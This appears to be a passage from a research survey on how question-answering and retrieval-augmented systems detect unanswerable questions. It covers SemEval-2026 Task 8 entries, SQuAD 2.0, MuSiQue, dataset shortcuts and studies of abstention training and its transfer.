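In their results, models did consistently badly on underspecified questions, which come with passages, because they tended to assume one interpretation and answer it. Relevant-looking text could plausibly make models readier to answer both these questions and ones whose answer is missing, although spotting a vague question is a different skill from spotting a missing answer.

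### How four systems abstained in Task C

Task C used the same 507 test questions as Task B, but systems had to find up to ten passages for each question themselves. Task C closed first on ACL's timetable, so entrants could not use Task B's blank fields to identify the unanswerable questions.

The winning score was 0.586, well below the 0.783 that won Task B for Bondarenko and colleagues. Four of the teams describe quite different ways of deciding when to abstain.

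Lupart and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 their top five passages and, as in Task B, no instruction about declining to answer. They found that its replies stayed fairly faithful to the passages even on unanswerable questions, but did not always say that information was missing. Replies to these questions that don't say so score 0. If a user asks where the Cardinals play this week and the system accurately reports their 2017 schedule, the passages support every claim, but the IDK judge would probably not count the reply as an abstention.

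In *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, Meng and Ilvovsky (2026) handled abstention with one line of the prompt, telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to say "I do not have specific information" if the documents did not contain enough to answer.

Elchafei, Emam and colleagues (2026), in *H-RAG at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, also relied on the prompt, but their instructions were in tension. They told GPT-5 to answer as if the knowledge were its own and never to mention the context, but also to say so naturally if information was insufficient, without referring to missing context. The system got a judge score of 0.65 but a faithfulness score of only 0.27, as one would expect if the model often answered from memory. Elchafei and colleagues do not report an abstention rate, but it was probably low. If the system had abstained on all 97 unanswerable questions, its algorithmic score of 0.25 would mean it averaged only about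 0.03 on the other 332, which is implausible given its judge score.

Athanasiou and colleagues built the most elaborate mechanism. Three GPT-4o judges check whether the passages are relevant, whether the extracted sentences cover the question, and whether the draft answer is adequate. An arbiter then weighs their verdicts by confidence.

| Team | How the system abstains | Task B score | Task C score | Task C rank (of 29) |
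|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athanasiou and colleagues | Empty-field check in Task B, three judges and an arbiter in Task C | 0.770 | 0.541 | 11 |
| Meng and Ilvovsky | One line in the prompt | Did not enter | 0.531 | 15 |
| Lupart and colleagues | No instruction to abstain | 0.512 | 0.487 | 20 |
| Elchafei and colleagues | Prompt asks the model to say so naturally | Did not enter | 0.324 | Not reported |

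The three judges seem to have worked little better than the single line in the prompt. The two systems had the same faithfulness score (0.73) and judge score (0.60), and their algorithmic scores differed only slightly. They also used different retrieval and language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judges.

Only Athanasiou and colleagues report how often their system abstained correctly with retrieved passages, and only on the development data. It correctly refused 21.8% of the unanswerable questions (12 of 55) and wrongly refused 4.2% of the answerable ones (about 33 of 777), so nearly three-quarters of its refusals were mistakes. A stricter version correctly refused 15 of the 55 but wrongly refused about 60 answerable questions. They found that the passage and sentence judges often correctly rejected weak evidence, while the answer judge accepted any plausible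 answer. Without the answer judge, the system refused more unanswerable questions but also far more answerable ones.

Such a mechanism raises the score only if enough questions are unanswerable. A correct refusal gains a full point, and a wrong one loses whatever the answer would have earned, say 0.6. On the development data, the 12 correct refusals would not have made up for the 33 wrong ones. At the same rates on the test set, about 21 correct refusals would outweigh 14 wrong ones and raise the score by about 0.03.

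### Comparing Task B with Task C

Athanasiou and colleagues give two conflicting explanations for the drop from 0.770 to 0.541 in their results. They first attribute it to accumulating retrieval errors, and later to the classification of questions as answerable or unanswerable "rather than retrieval or generation quality".

A rough calculation supports the second explanation. In Task B, their empty-field check should have earned full marks on all 97 unanswerable questions. If the Task C system abstained on 21.8% of them, as it did in development, each metric would fall by 0.18 even if scores on all other questions stayed the same. The overall score would then drop to 0.587, which would account for about four-fifths of the actual fall. If the system abstained on half of them, the lost marks would account for about half of the fall.

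The system that Lupart and colleagues entered had no such check, and its score fell by only 0.03 from Task B to Task C. It trailed the system with the check by 0.26 in Task B but by only 0.05 in Task C. Both teams had excellent retrieval, so the loss of the check seems to be the main reason the gap narrowed.

Retrieved passages noticeably lower scores on answerable questions. On IBM's competition page, which lists scores for bare models on MTRAG, GPT-4o scores 0.60 with reference passages and 0.53 with retrieved ones. It had abstained on only 11 of the 55 unanswerable questions in the reference setting, so losing all of those abstentions would lower its score by less than 0.03. The rest of the drop must come from questions that the collection can at least partly answer.

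The blank fields can also make retrieval look better than it is. Without the adjustment for abstention, Lupart and colleagues scored higher in Task C (0.562) than in Task B (0.527), and they take this as a sign of strong retrieval. Most of the difference comes from faithfulness, which was 0.80 in Task C and 0.59 in Task B. But a faithfulness metric has little to check a reply against when there are no passages. On MTRAG's unanswerable questions in the reference setting, even the annotators' corrected replies scored only about 0.2 for faithfulness before the adjustment. If the same happened in Task B, the 97 blank fields would explain more than half of the gap in faithfulness.

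Task C can penalize a model for abstaining when its passages lack the answer, because the task's labels describe the document collection, not the passages that a system retrieved. Meng and Ilvovsky report that their top five results in the retrieval task contained no relevant passage for 16.8% of the test questions, or about 56 of the 332 questions with reference passages. A model that followed its instructions would decline most of these and score 0 each time, while a model that ignored its instructions and answered from memory could earn points.

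A cleaner comparison would keep the reference passages for the answerable questions and use retrieved passages only for the unanswerable ones. Katsis and colleagues have already generated the replies this requires, since their second setting supplied five search results with each of the 55 unanswerable questions, but each model's abstention rate on those 55 is missing. The same rate should be easy to calculate for the Task C systems from their replies, which IBM promised to release after the competition.

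## SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue: unanswerable questions built to resist shortcuts

Researchers knew long before MTRAGEval that a program could often spot unanswerable questions without reading. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0 because existing datasets either had no unanswerable questions or had automatically generated ones that were easy to identify. The original SQuAD (Stanford Question Answering Dataset) paired Wikipedia paragraphs with questions whose answers always appeared in the text, so a model could do well by picking the phrase that seemed most related to the question, without checking that it was an answer. SQuAD 2.0 adds 53,775 unanswerable questions about the same paragraphs.

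Every SQuAD 2.0 question comes with one paragraph, so a model can't identify unanswerable questions by checking for an empty context. Answerable and unanswerable questions also share paragraphs, so the paragraph alone is almost useless for predicting whether a question is answerable.

### Relevance and a plausible wrong answer

Rajpurkar and colleagues required that an unanswerable question be relevant to the paragraph and that the paragraph contain a plausible wrong answer of the type the question asks for.

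Requiring relevance is meant to keep programs from detecting unanswerable questions by counting the words they share with the paragraph, a method that is enough to catch mismatches such as the paragraph about salmon. The paragraph must also contain a plausible answer, because otherwise a program could just check whether the right type of answer appears. For example, if a question asks which company someone founded in 1992 and the paragraph mentions no company, the program can abstain without understanding anything else.

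One of the paper's examples uses a paragraph about conservation law. It mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" A program that counts shared words finds "1937 treaty" in the text and classifies the question as answerable, while one that looks for the name of a law finds the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The paragraph never names the treaty, but a model has to process the meaning of the sentence to detect that.

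Crowdworkers wrote SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions at a recommended pace of seven minutes per paragraph. They saw the existing answerable questions, which encouraged them to write similar ones, and they highlighted a plausible wrong answer in the text. When the three models in the paper answered an unanswerable question, they gave exactly the highlighted phrase about half the time, and so did human test-takers.

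### Hand-written questions against automatic ones

Paying people to write 53,775 questions is expensive, so Rajpurkar and colleagues checked whether two cheaper methods would work as well. TF-IDF pairing keeps an existing question but replaces its paragraph with the one from the same article that shares the most words with the question, with rare words counting for more. Rule-based editing changes the question instead, replacing names and numbers with similar ones and some other words with their opposites. For example, "In what year did the Sydney Opera House open?" might become "In what year did the Melbourne Opera House open?"

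They trained three neural models separately on each kind of unanswerable question and tested each model on the kind it was trained on. All three tests used the same articles and answerable questions, with roughly one unanswerable question for each answerable one. The score is F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference on answerable questions. On unanswerable questions, abstaining earns full marks and any answer earns zero.

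| Model | Rule-based edits | TF-IDF pairing | Crowd-written (SQuAD 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF-No-Answer | 84.8 | 76.6 | 62.6 |
| DocumentQA No-Answer | 84.8 | 79.2 | 64.8 |
| DocumentQA No-Answer with ELMo | 89.6 | 83.0 | 67.6 |

The best model scored 15.4 points lower on SQuAD 2.0's crowd-written questions than with TF-IDF pairing, and 22.0 points lower than with rule-based edits. A program that always abstains would score about 50 on each test. The best model beat that score by about 33 points with TF-IDF pairing and 40 with rule-based edits, but by only 18 on SQuAD 2.0.

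These scores are out of date, since the models predate today's large language models. In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, Asai and Choi (2021) note that by January 2021 several systems had passed the human score of 89.5 that Rajpurkar and colleagues reported for SQuAD 2.0.

The order of the columns is still informative, because the rule-based edits were the easiest to detect even though they seem to meet both requirements. The edited question is still about the paragraph's subject, and the answer to the original question is still there as bait. But Rajpurkar and colleagues point out that the edits are not very diverse, and a model trained on thousands of them can presumably learn to recognize them. "Melbourne", for example, may not occur anywhere in the paragraph. The two requirements are therefore not enough if one mechanical process produces all the unanswerable questions.

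The TF-IDF result is weaker evidence against retrieved distractors in general, because the search covered a single article and Rajpurkar and colleagues found that the paragraphs it returned were often not very relevant. A modern search over a large collection can return much more relevant paragraphs.

### Cues that remained in the questions

SQuAD 2.0 uses the same paragraphs for answerable and unanswerable questions, so any remaining cue must lie in the question's wording or in how it matches the text, and later researchers found cues of both kinds.

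Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, found that negation in a SQuAD 2.0 question often signals that it is unanswerable. A third of the training questions are unanswerable, but the share is 85% among questions containing "n't" and 89% among questions containing "never". They then negated the test questions, turning "Who was the Norse leader" into "Who wasn't the Norse leader". A model trained on SQuAD 2.0 gave the original answer less than 3% of the time, while models trained on four other datasets gave it 48–94% of the time. Either an understanding of negation or a habit of abstaining whenever "n't" appears would produce this result. The cue can help with only a minority of items, since negation accounted for 9 of the 100 unanswerable questions that Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected by hand.

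With the question deleted, Sen and Saffari's model scored 49.5, compared with its usual 75.6. A program that always abstains would score 50.1 on the same items, so the model may simply have abstained when it had no question. That possibility weakens their reading of the score as a sign that some items don't require the question.

Asai and Choi offer a better measure of how much the wording reveals. They trained a classifier to predict answerability from the question alone, and it was right on 63.0% of SQuAD 2.0 items, compared with 50.0% for guessing. The wording of the crowdworkers' questions gave some clue to answerability, but far too little to explain the 94.1% accuracy of a model that also saw the paragraph.

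Word overlap between the question and the paragraph also remained a useful cue, though the relevance requirement had made it less reliable. Sen and Saffari found that more of their models correctly abstained when fewer of the question's words appeared in the paragraph.

Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, tested the same weakness with answerable questions. They added a sentence to the paragraph that resembled the question but did not answer it. For a question about the body of water to the east, the new sentence named one to the west. The right answer was still in the paragraph, yet models trained on SQuAD 2.0 switched from a correct answer to "unanswerable" on 15–21% of the questions. The models seem to have relied too heavily on the sentence that best matched the question.

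Training on SQuAD 2.0 had still improved these models' reading. When Tran and colleagues forced them to answer, they handled the added sentences better than models trained on the original SQuAD. RoBERTa scored 75.1 when trained on SQuAD 2.0 and 70.5 when trained on the original.

### MuSiQue: the same question with a link missing

In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) did the reverse, keeping the question and changing the paragraphs. Their questions are multi-hop, so answering one, such as "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", takes a chain of two to four facts from different paragraphs.

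MuSiQue built its questions from pairs of simple questions in existing datasets, where the answer to one appears in the other. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) leads to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba). MuSiQue discarded a pair if a trained model could answer the first question without any paragraph, or the second with the first answer (here, Nujoma's name) hidden. Crowdworkers then combined the remaining pairs and longer chains into 24,814 single questions.

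Testing whether a model can answer without a paragraph guards against answers from memory. But the test is dated, because the models that Trivedi and colleagues used stored far fewer facts than a current language model, which may well be able to name Namibia's second president unaided.

Each question comes with 20 paragraphs. A few contain the answers to the simple questions in the chain, and the rest are distractors found by searching with those questions after removing the intermediate answers.

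For the unanswerable version, Trivedi and colleagues pick one of the simple questions at random and exclude every paragraph that contains its answer. If they pick the one about Nujoma's successor, they exclude every paragraph that mentions Pohamba but can keep one that calls Nujoma the first president. They fill the context back up to 20 paragraphs in the usual way. A model can follow the chain as far as Nujoma but must then detect that his successor is missing from the context. The full dataset, MuSiQue-Full, contains every question twice, once with each set of paragraphs.

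Excluding every paragraph that contains the answer, not just the known supporting one, addresses the problem of a second passage stating the same fact, but imperfectly. One of the researchers judged 50 items by hand and disagreed with the label on five. Similarly, a manual inspection of 100 SQuAD 2.0 questions labeled unanswerable found that 7 had an answer in the paragraph.

The paragraphs now differ between the two versions, so they could themselves contain cues. To test for this, Trivedi and colleagues gave a model the 20 paragraphs without the question and asked it to identify the supporting ones. When the distractors came from the whole of Wikipedia, the model scored 66.4 out of 100. The supporting paragraphs came from older question-answering datasets and were evidently recognisable as such. The score fell to zero when the distractors were paragraphs that support other questions in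 the same pool.

MuSiQue uses the second kind of distractor. With the first kind, a program could perhaps have detected a missing link without knowing the question, by counting the paragraphs that looked like supporting ones.

### Scoring in pairs

Trivedi and colleagues score the two versions of a question together. A model has to say whether each set of paragraphs is sufficient, and it earns nothing for the pair if it gets either one wrong. If it gets both right, it earns its F1 score for the answer on the answerable version. For *N* pairs,

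$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,c'_i\,f_i$$

where *c* is 1 if the model accepts the sufficient paragraphs and 0 otherwise, *c′* is 1 if it rejects the insufficient ones and 0 otherwise, and *f* is the F1 score of its answer.

MuSiQue-Full gives credit only when a program correctly judges both the answerable and unanswerable versions of a question. A program that always abstains gets about half the marks on SQuAD 2.0 but zero on MuSiQue-Full, and one that always answers also gets zero there. So does a program that looks only at the question, because the question is the same in both versions and the program must give the same verdict on each.

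The table compares the paired score with F1 on the answerable questions alone. The last three models are intentionally limited to show how well a model could score by using a shortcut.

| Model | Answerable questions only | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reads all paragraphs at once | 40.7 | 24.0 |
| Selects paragraphs, then answers | 52.3 | 34.8 |
| Step by step, reading all paragraphs | 46.4 | 32.2 |
| Step by step, selecting paragraphs | 49.0 | 32.2 |
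| Sees a single paragraph | 35.7 | 2.3 |
| Sees the paragraphs but not the question | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Sees the question but not the paragraphs | 4.6 | 0.0 |

The four full models lost between 14 and 18 points. Both the added task and the stricter scoring contributed to the drop, so we can't calculate an abstention rate from it. But the best model kept two-thirds of its score, and it would have kept only a quarter if it had decided by coin flip whether the context was sufficient.

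The single-paragraph model scored 35.7 on the answerable questions, not far behind a model that read everything, even though one paragraph can't be enough to answer a question that depends on several. It scored almost nothing when each answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one.

In MuSiQue, the answerable and unanswerable versions of a question both come with 20 paragraphs, so a model can't tell them apart by checking whether the context is empty. Pairing alone would not have prevented this shortcut, because the same check would classify every pair correctly if the unanswerable versions came without paragraphs.

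### Questions that nobody wrote to be unanswerable

Both datasets are artificial. Few people would type MuSiQue's "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" into a search engine. Asai and Choi studied Natural Questions, which consists of Google searches, and TyDi QA, which consists of questions written by native speakers of 11 languages. The people who asked these questions wanted to know the answers. An annotator later looked for each answer on a Wikipedia page, and in each of these collections at least half of the training questions were unanswerable from that page.

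Asai and Choi compared how well models could predict answerability with and without the text:

| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the more common label | 50.0% | 58.9% | 58.2% |
| Question only | 63.0% | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Question and text | 94.1% | 82.5% | 79.4% |

They take the question-only results as a sign that crowdworkers' questions reveal less about whether they are answerable than search users' questions do. The raw percentages exaggerate the difference, because the three datasets have different proportions of unanswerable questions. On all three, using the question alone scores 12 to 14 points higher than always choosing the more common label.

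The datasets differ most in how much the text adds, which is 31 points on SQuAD 2.0 but only 9 or 10 on the other two. Length is part of the reason, since a Natural Questions page averages about 131 paragraphs and a SQuAD item has one. Label disagreement is another part. Two annotators of Natural Questions agreed on answerability only 78.9% of the time, so a model that scores 82.5% may have little room to improve.

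The questions are also unanswerable for different reasons. Of 450 unanswerable Natural Questions items that Asai and Choi examined, 38% were too vague or garbled to have an answer. Another 25% were ordinary factual questions whose page lacked the answer, and 20% needed a longer explanation than any single paragraph gave. The rest needed several paragraphs, rested on a false premise or had the wrong label. The full model wrongly treated 7% of the vague or garbled questions as answerable, compared with 24% of the factual ones.

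The factual questions are the most similar to what a RAG system encounters when its search goes wrong. For "who sang the song angel of my life", the page was about Billy Joel's song "My Life", and the model confidently answered "Billy Joel". Like the Bald Eagle Protection Act, this is a plausible wrong answer found in the text, although nobody put it there on purpose.

A language model trained on the web may also be able to answer many of these questions from memory. Asai and Choi found answers to about three-quarters of the factual ones on websites outside Wikipedia.

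### Recent models on both datasets

Researchers still use both datasets. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), for example, uses SQuAD 2.0 to test whether a model resists surface cues and MuSiQue to test whether it detects a gap in a chain of reasoning.

The best models now score close to the limit of what SQuAD 2.0's labels can measure. *SAGE-QA* tested five models on 10,000 items, about half of them unanswerable, then fine-tuned the three open-weight models on 87,000 training examples. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, have since been superseded.

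| Model | Abstention rate | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.5% | Not run |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | Not run |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.1% | 94.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 60.2% | 94.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9% | 88.1% |

Claude and Gemini did not achieve their rates by refusing everything, since they wrongly abstained on only about 3% of the answerable questions.

Many of Claude's and Gemini's remaining errors may come from mislabelled questions. *SAGE-QA* had another language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, judge the answers that Claude and Gemini gave to questions labelled unanswerable. The judge saw the paragraph but not the label, and it accepted over 90% of these answers as fully supported. If the judge was right, each model failed to abstain on less than 1% of the unanswerable questions. No human checked these verdicts, and a language model may be fooled by the same questions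 as the models it judges. But the accepted answers cover 8% of the unanswerable questions for Claude and 10% for Gemini, close to the 7% that Rajpurkar and colleagues found to be mislabelled in 2018.

If about 7% of the unanswerable questions actually have answers, a perfect reader would abstain on about 93% of them. Two of the fine-tuned models abstain more often than that. The 7% estimate comes from only 100 questions, so the excess could be noise, but the fine-tuned models may also have learned the habits of SQuAD's crowdworkers.

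MuSiQue is much harder than SQuAD 2.0, at least for small models. In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B whether a passage contained enough information to answer a question, using test sets where half the questions were answerable. The model was right 85.6% of the time on SQuAD 2.0 but only 53.5% on MuSiQue-Full, barely better than guessing. A current frontier model would probably do much better, since Qwen2.5-7B dates from 2024 and has only 7 billion parameters.

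Many recent papers use an easier version of MuSiQue. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) uses one that replaces the supporting paragraphs with similar ones that don't answer the question. Luo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on a curated version, and it scored 58.9%. Because these versions differ, results on "MuSiQue" are not always comparable.

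Fine-tuning also helps on MuSiQue, but the skill transfers poorly to other datasets. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to judge sufficiency on MuSiQue-Full, where it then scored 81.6%. When fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0 instead, it scored 89.2% on SQuAD 2.0 but only 59.1% on MuSiQue-Full. Lavi and colleagues' classifier, which reads a model's internal activations, also detected far fewer unanswerable questions on datasets it had not been trained on. This limits SQuAD 2.0's usefulness as training data, though *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) uses it successfully against a cruder shortcut.

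A simpler detector transferred much better. Luo and colleagues averaged Qwen2.5-7B's internal activations on answerable items, subtracted the average on unanswerable ones, and scored new items by how far their activations lay along the resulting direction. A direction computed from SQuAD 2.0 classified 68.7% of MuSiQue-Full items correctly, almost as good as one computed from MuSiQue-Full itself (70.0%) and well above the model's 53.5% when asked whether the passage was sufficient. The two datasets therefore seem to share something beyond their separate cues, and the model's activations partly reflect that an answer is missing even when it responds that the passage is sufficient.

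## A model trained to abstain on random passages

Pairing questions with random passages is the easiest way to make them unanswerable, and researchers have used such pairs to both train and test models. In *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, models trained this way abstained on 98% of questions paired with random text, but on only about 1% when the text was on the question's subject and still lacked the answer.

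### The experiment

Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) had built the training data for *DisentQA* from 85,540 questions in Natural Questions, each with a Wikipedia passage that answers it. They made two unanswerable copies of every question, one with a random passage and one with no passage, and set the target output for both to "unanswerable". The 2024 study fine-tuned T5-Large and T5-XL, two sizes of a Google language model from 2019, on this data.

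For the tests, the researchers had ChatGPT write passages of one or two sentences. For the question "Who is the actor who plays King Joffrey?", the passage about the question praises the performance but never names the actor. The passage about the answer describes Jack Gleeson walking through Dublin and going home to paint, and never mentions the role. A third kind of passage discusses the question and then the answer without connecting them. A fourth kind replaces the correct answer in the third with a wrong one of the same type.

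The table gives the abstention rates. The last two columns are for models that also trained on unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0.

| Passage | T5-Large | T5-XL | T5-Large + SQuAD 2.0 | T5-XL + SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 98.3% | 98.0% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| About the question | 0.8% | 1.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| About the answer | 78.2% | 68.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| About both, unconnected | 0.2% | 0.4% | Not run | Not run |
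| The same, with a wrong answer | 0.2% | 0.8% | Not run | Not run |

The study's explanation is that random passages are so irrelevant that a simple heuristic can spot them. In training, every passage on the question's subject contained the answer, and every off-topic passage lacked it. The rules "abstain if the passage is off-topic" and "abstain if the answer is missing" therefore give the same output on every training example that has a passage. They also give the same output on a test made with random passages, so that test can't show which rule the model learned. The rules give different outputs when a passage is on-topic but lacks the answer, and on those passages both models almost always followed the relevance rule.

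The study raises this as a possibility but doesn't test it directly, though the results fit it well. ChatGPT's writing style can't explain the fall to 1.1%, because ChatGPT also wrote the passages about the answer, and T5-XL abstained 68.1% of the time on those.

The study also suggests that the model may have a "confirmation bias", a preference for answers it already remembers. T5-XL copied the correct answer from 70.7% of the passages that discussed the question and mentioned the answer separately. When a wrong name replaced the correct one, T5-XL still copied the wrong name 60.2% of the time. Memory therefore seems to account for only about 10 percentage points, and the model mostly copied whatever suitable name was there.

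Training on random passages does not always teach a model to abstain on them. Neeman and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 on the same kinds of example, and it abstained on 100% of questions with no passage but only 27.7% of those with a random one. When they added passages edited to support a wrong answer and trained the model to give that answer, it abstained on 99.3% of questions with a random passage. The 2024 study reached 98% without such passages and reports that they made no difference. It is unclear why the two results conflict. Both 11-billion-parameter models would have scored perfectly on a test with only empty contexts.

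### Adding questions from SQuAD 2.0

As a remedy, the researchers added SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, which crowdworkers wrote to resemble answerable ones about the same paragraph. Abstention on passages about the question rose from about 1% to 99.9%. This surprised the researchers because Natural Questions had claimed that SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions should be trivial to detect. If so, a model could learn to detect them without learning anything useful for harder passages.

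The near-perfect scores are somewhat suspect. The study reports only abstention on unanswerable questions, so a model that always abstained would get 100% in every row. The extra data could also have introduced a new shortcut. If the researchers added only the unanswerable half of SQuAD 2.0, all the answerable training passages still came from Natural Questions, and the model could have learned to abstain on related text in any other style, including ChatGPT's. A test on ChatGPT passages that contain the answer would have shown whether the model had either problem.

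### From one kind of unanswerable question to another

Other studies found that training on SQuAD 2.0 transfers poorly. In *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021) fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD 2.0 and then tested it on very simple questions about single sentences. For example, BERT was given the sentence "He was arrested for his crimes" and asked when the arrest took place. It abstained on 78.4% of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions but on only 28.5% of questions like this one, where the sentence contains no date. When the sentence contained a date or place that could pass for an answer, it abstained on 20.8%.

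These questions look easier than SQuAD's, but they may require a different skill. Crowdworkers often made a SQuAD question unanswerable by changing a detail so that it contradicted the paragraph. The arrest question is consistent with the sentence, but the sentence gives no date.

A further experiment supports this reading. Before the SQuAD training, Sulem and colleagues trained BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the two abstention rates on the simple questions rose to 75.6% and 46.4%. When they trained it only to separate contradictions from everything else, the rates reached only 47.2% and 26.0%, even though this version of the model did best on SQuAD 2.0. BERT seems to have needed examples of missing information as well as contradiction.

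Transfer fails in the other direction too. In *AGent*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) paired answerable questions with other paragraphs that shared many of their words. They kept the pairs that at least two of six trained models wrongly tried to answer, then removed those that probably did have an answer. They built one set this way from SQuAD and another from HotpotQA, and trained six BERT-family models on each. The table gives average F1, which on unanswerable questions equals the abstention rate.

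| Training data | Crowd-written unanswerable (SQuAD 2.0) | Retrieved unanswerable (SQuAD) | Answerable (SQuAD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 79.2 | 49.4 | 84.6 |
| SQuAD with retrieved paragraphs | 29.6 | 81.4 | 87.0 |
| HotpotQA with retrieved paragraphs | 46.1 | 87.6 | 59.1 |

The 49.4 is partly due to the filter, which kept only questions that similar models got wrong. But models trained on retrieved paragraphs abstained on only 29.6% of SQuAD 2.0's questions, which were not filtered this way. The HotpotQA models may have reached 87.6 simply by abstaining too much, since they also did badly on answerable SQuAD questions.

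Tran and Kretchmar (2024), in *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, found nearly the same gaps and tracked one of them during training. As RoBERTa got better at SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, it got worse at the retrieved ones. They attribute part of this to the standard training method, which treats "no answer" as an answer at a marker at the start of the input. In their replacement, an unanswerable question has no answer location, and the model abstains if no phrase scores above zero. Across three models trained on SQuAD 2.0, abstention on the retrieved questions rose from 47.3% to 61.7%, while F1 on answerable questions fell from 83.3 to 80.7.

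### Adversarial edits to answerable questions

Training on unanswerable questions can also make a model abstain when it shouldn't. In their earlier study of SQuAD 2.0, Tran and colleagues added to the paragraph a sentence that repeated most of the question but inserted "not". For a question about which choice is "typically left independent", the new sentence named a choice that is "typically left not independent". The right answer was still in the paragraph, yet F1 fell by 57 to 61 points. On 38–45% of the questions, the models switched from a correct answer to "unanswerable". Here too, the models seem to have relied on the sentence that best matched the question.

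Tran and Kretchmar greatly reduced this weakness by giving about a fifth of the answerable training questions an artificial second answer, so that the model could no longer rely on only one place in the paragraph being relevant. Combined with the new training method, this cut the average loss under two such attacks from 40.7 points to 13.2. Without the second answers, the loss was 41.3.

Models trained on retrieved paragraphs were instead vulnerable to misspelled questions. When Tran and colleagues misspelled up to four words in each answerable question, RoBERTa's F1 fell from 88.6 to 34.5 if it had been trained on retrieved paragraphs, from 86.1 to 56.8 if trained on SQuAD 2.0, and from 92.2 to 71.9 if trained with no unanswerable questions. They do not identify the cause. One plausible explanation is that a retrieved paragraph without the answer usually lacks at least one of the question's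 key words, so the model learns to abstain when a key word is missing. It would then also abstain when a key word is misspelled, because the misspelled form does not appear in the paragraph.

### Abstention training in 2025 and 2026

T5, BERT and RoBERTa are older models that had to learn abstention from examples. A current model can often abstain when instructed to in the prompt, so a fall from 98% to 1% is little guide to how it would behave. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, for example, correct refusals fell only from 95% with random passages to 74% with passages from a keyword search. But the choice of unanswerable training examples still matters.

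In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of empty training passages. They trained small classifiers to predict from a language model's internal activations whether a passage contains the answer. They trained some classifiers on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions with their paragraphs, and others on the same questions with the paragraphs deleted. They did not change the language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

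The measure was AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random answerable item above a random unanswerable one. Guessing scores 0.5. Classifiers trained on empty fields scored between 0.998 and 1.000 when the unanswerable test items were also empty. When those items had their real paragraphs, the same classifiers scored between 0.534 and 0.924, depending on the model and the layer. In an early run, classifiers that made no mistakes on empty items did no better than chance on real paragraphs, because they had learned the empty-context shortcut.

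Zhang and colleagues repaired much of this damage by choosing the best of four layers and recalibrating the classifiers on real paragraphs. For Qwen, the classifier trained on empty fields then scored 0.923, against 0.947 for the one trained on real paragraphs. When the classifiers decided which of Qwen's answers to withhold, the one trained on empty fields withheld 1,060 correct answers and lowered F1 on SQuAD 2.0 from 81.5 to 78.7. The one trained on real paragraphs withheld 558 correct answers and raised F1 to 82.7, though that gain could be noise. With a simpler type of classifier, training on empty fields worked slightly better for Gemma.

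Negative examples don't always need to resemble valid ones, either. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained a model not to answer questions about images that don't support an answer. Training with random images suppressed unsupported answers as well as training with similar ones, although using similar images was associated with higher accuracy on valid images. The comparison covers only one architecture and one training run, so it is a reason for caution rather than a general result.

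Newer models also have trouble transferring between datasets. Across Luo and colleagues' four datasets, their fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B averaged 91% on the dataset it had trained on but 69% on the others, slightly below the 71% it scored with a plain prompt and no fine-tuning. Transfer may depend on why the questions are unanswerable. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) trained classifiers on model activations and found that they transferred consistently between SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, where the text lacks the answer, but much less reliably between these datasets and unanswerable maths problems.

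More encouraging results come from *Abstain-R1* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, which also refused more unanswerable questions on two benchmarks it had never seen. But a higher abstention rate on new questions doesn't by itself show that a model can tell which ones to decline. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a RAG benchmark, tested Trust-Align 3B, a model fine-tuned to abstain. Fine-tuning raised its abstention rate from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. The answerable questions it declined were only slightly harder than average for the other systems, which answered 65.7% of them correctly, compared with 68.5% of all answerable questions.

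Training can cause this excessive caution if the answerable examples contain no irrelevant text. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), the answerable examples normally include irrelevant documents. When the researchers left these out, the model declined many more questions that it should have answered. If irrelevant text appears only with unanswerable questions, a model can learn to abstain whenever irrelevant text is present.

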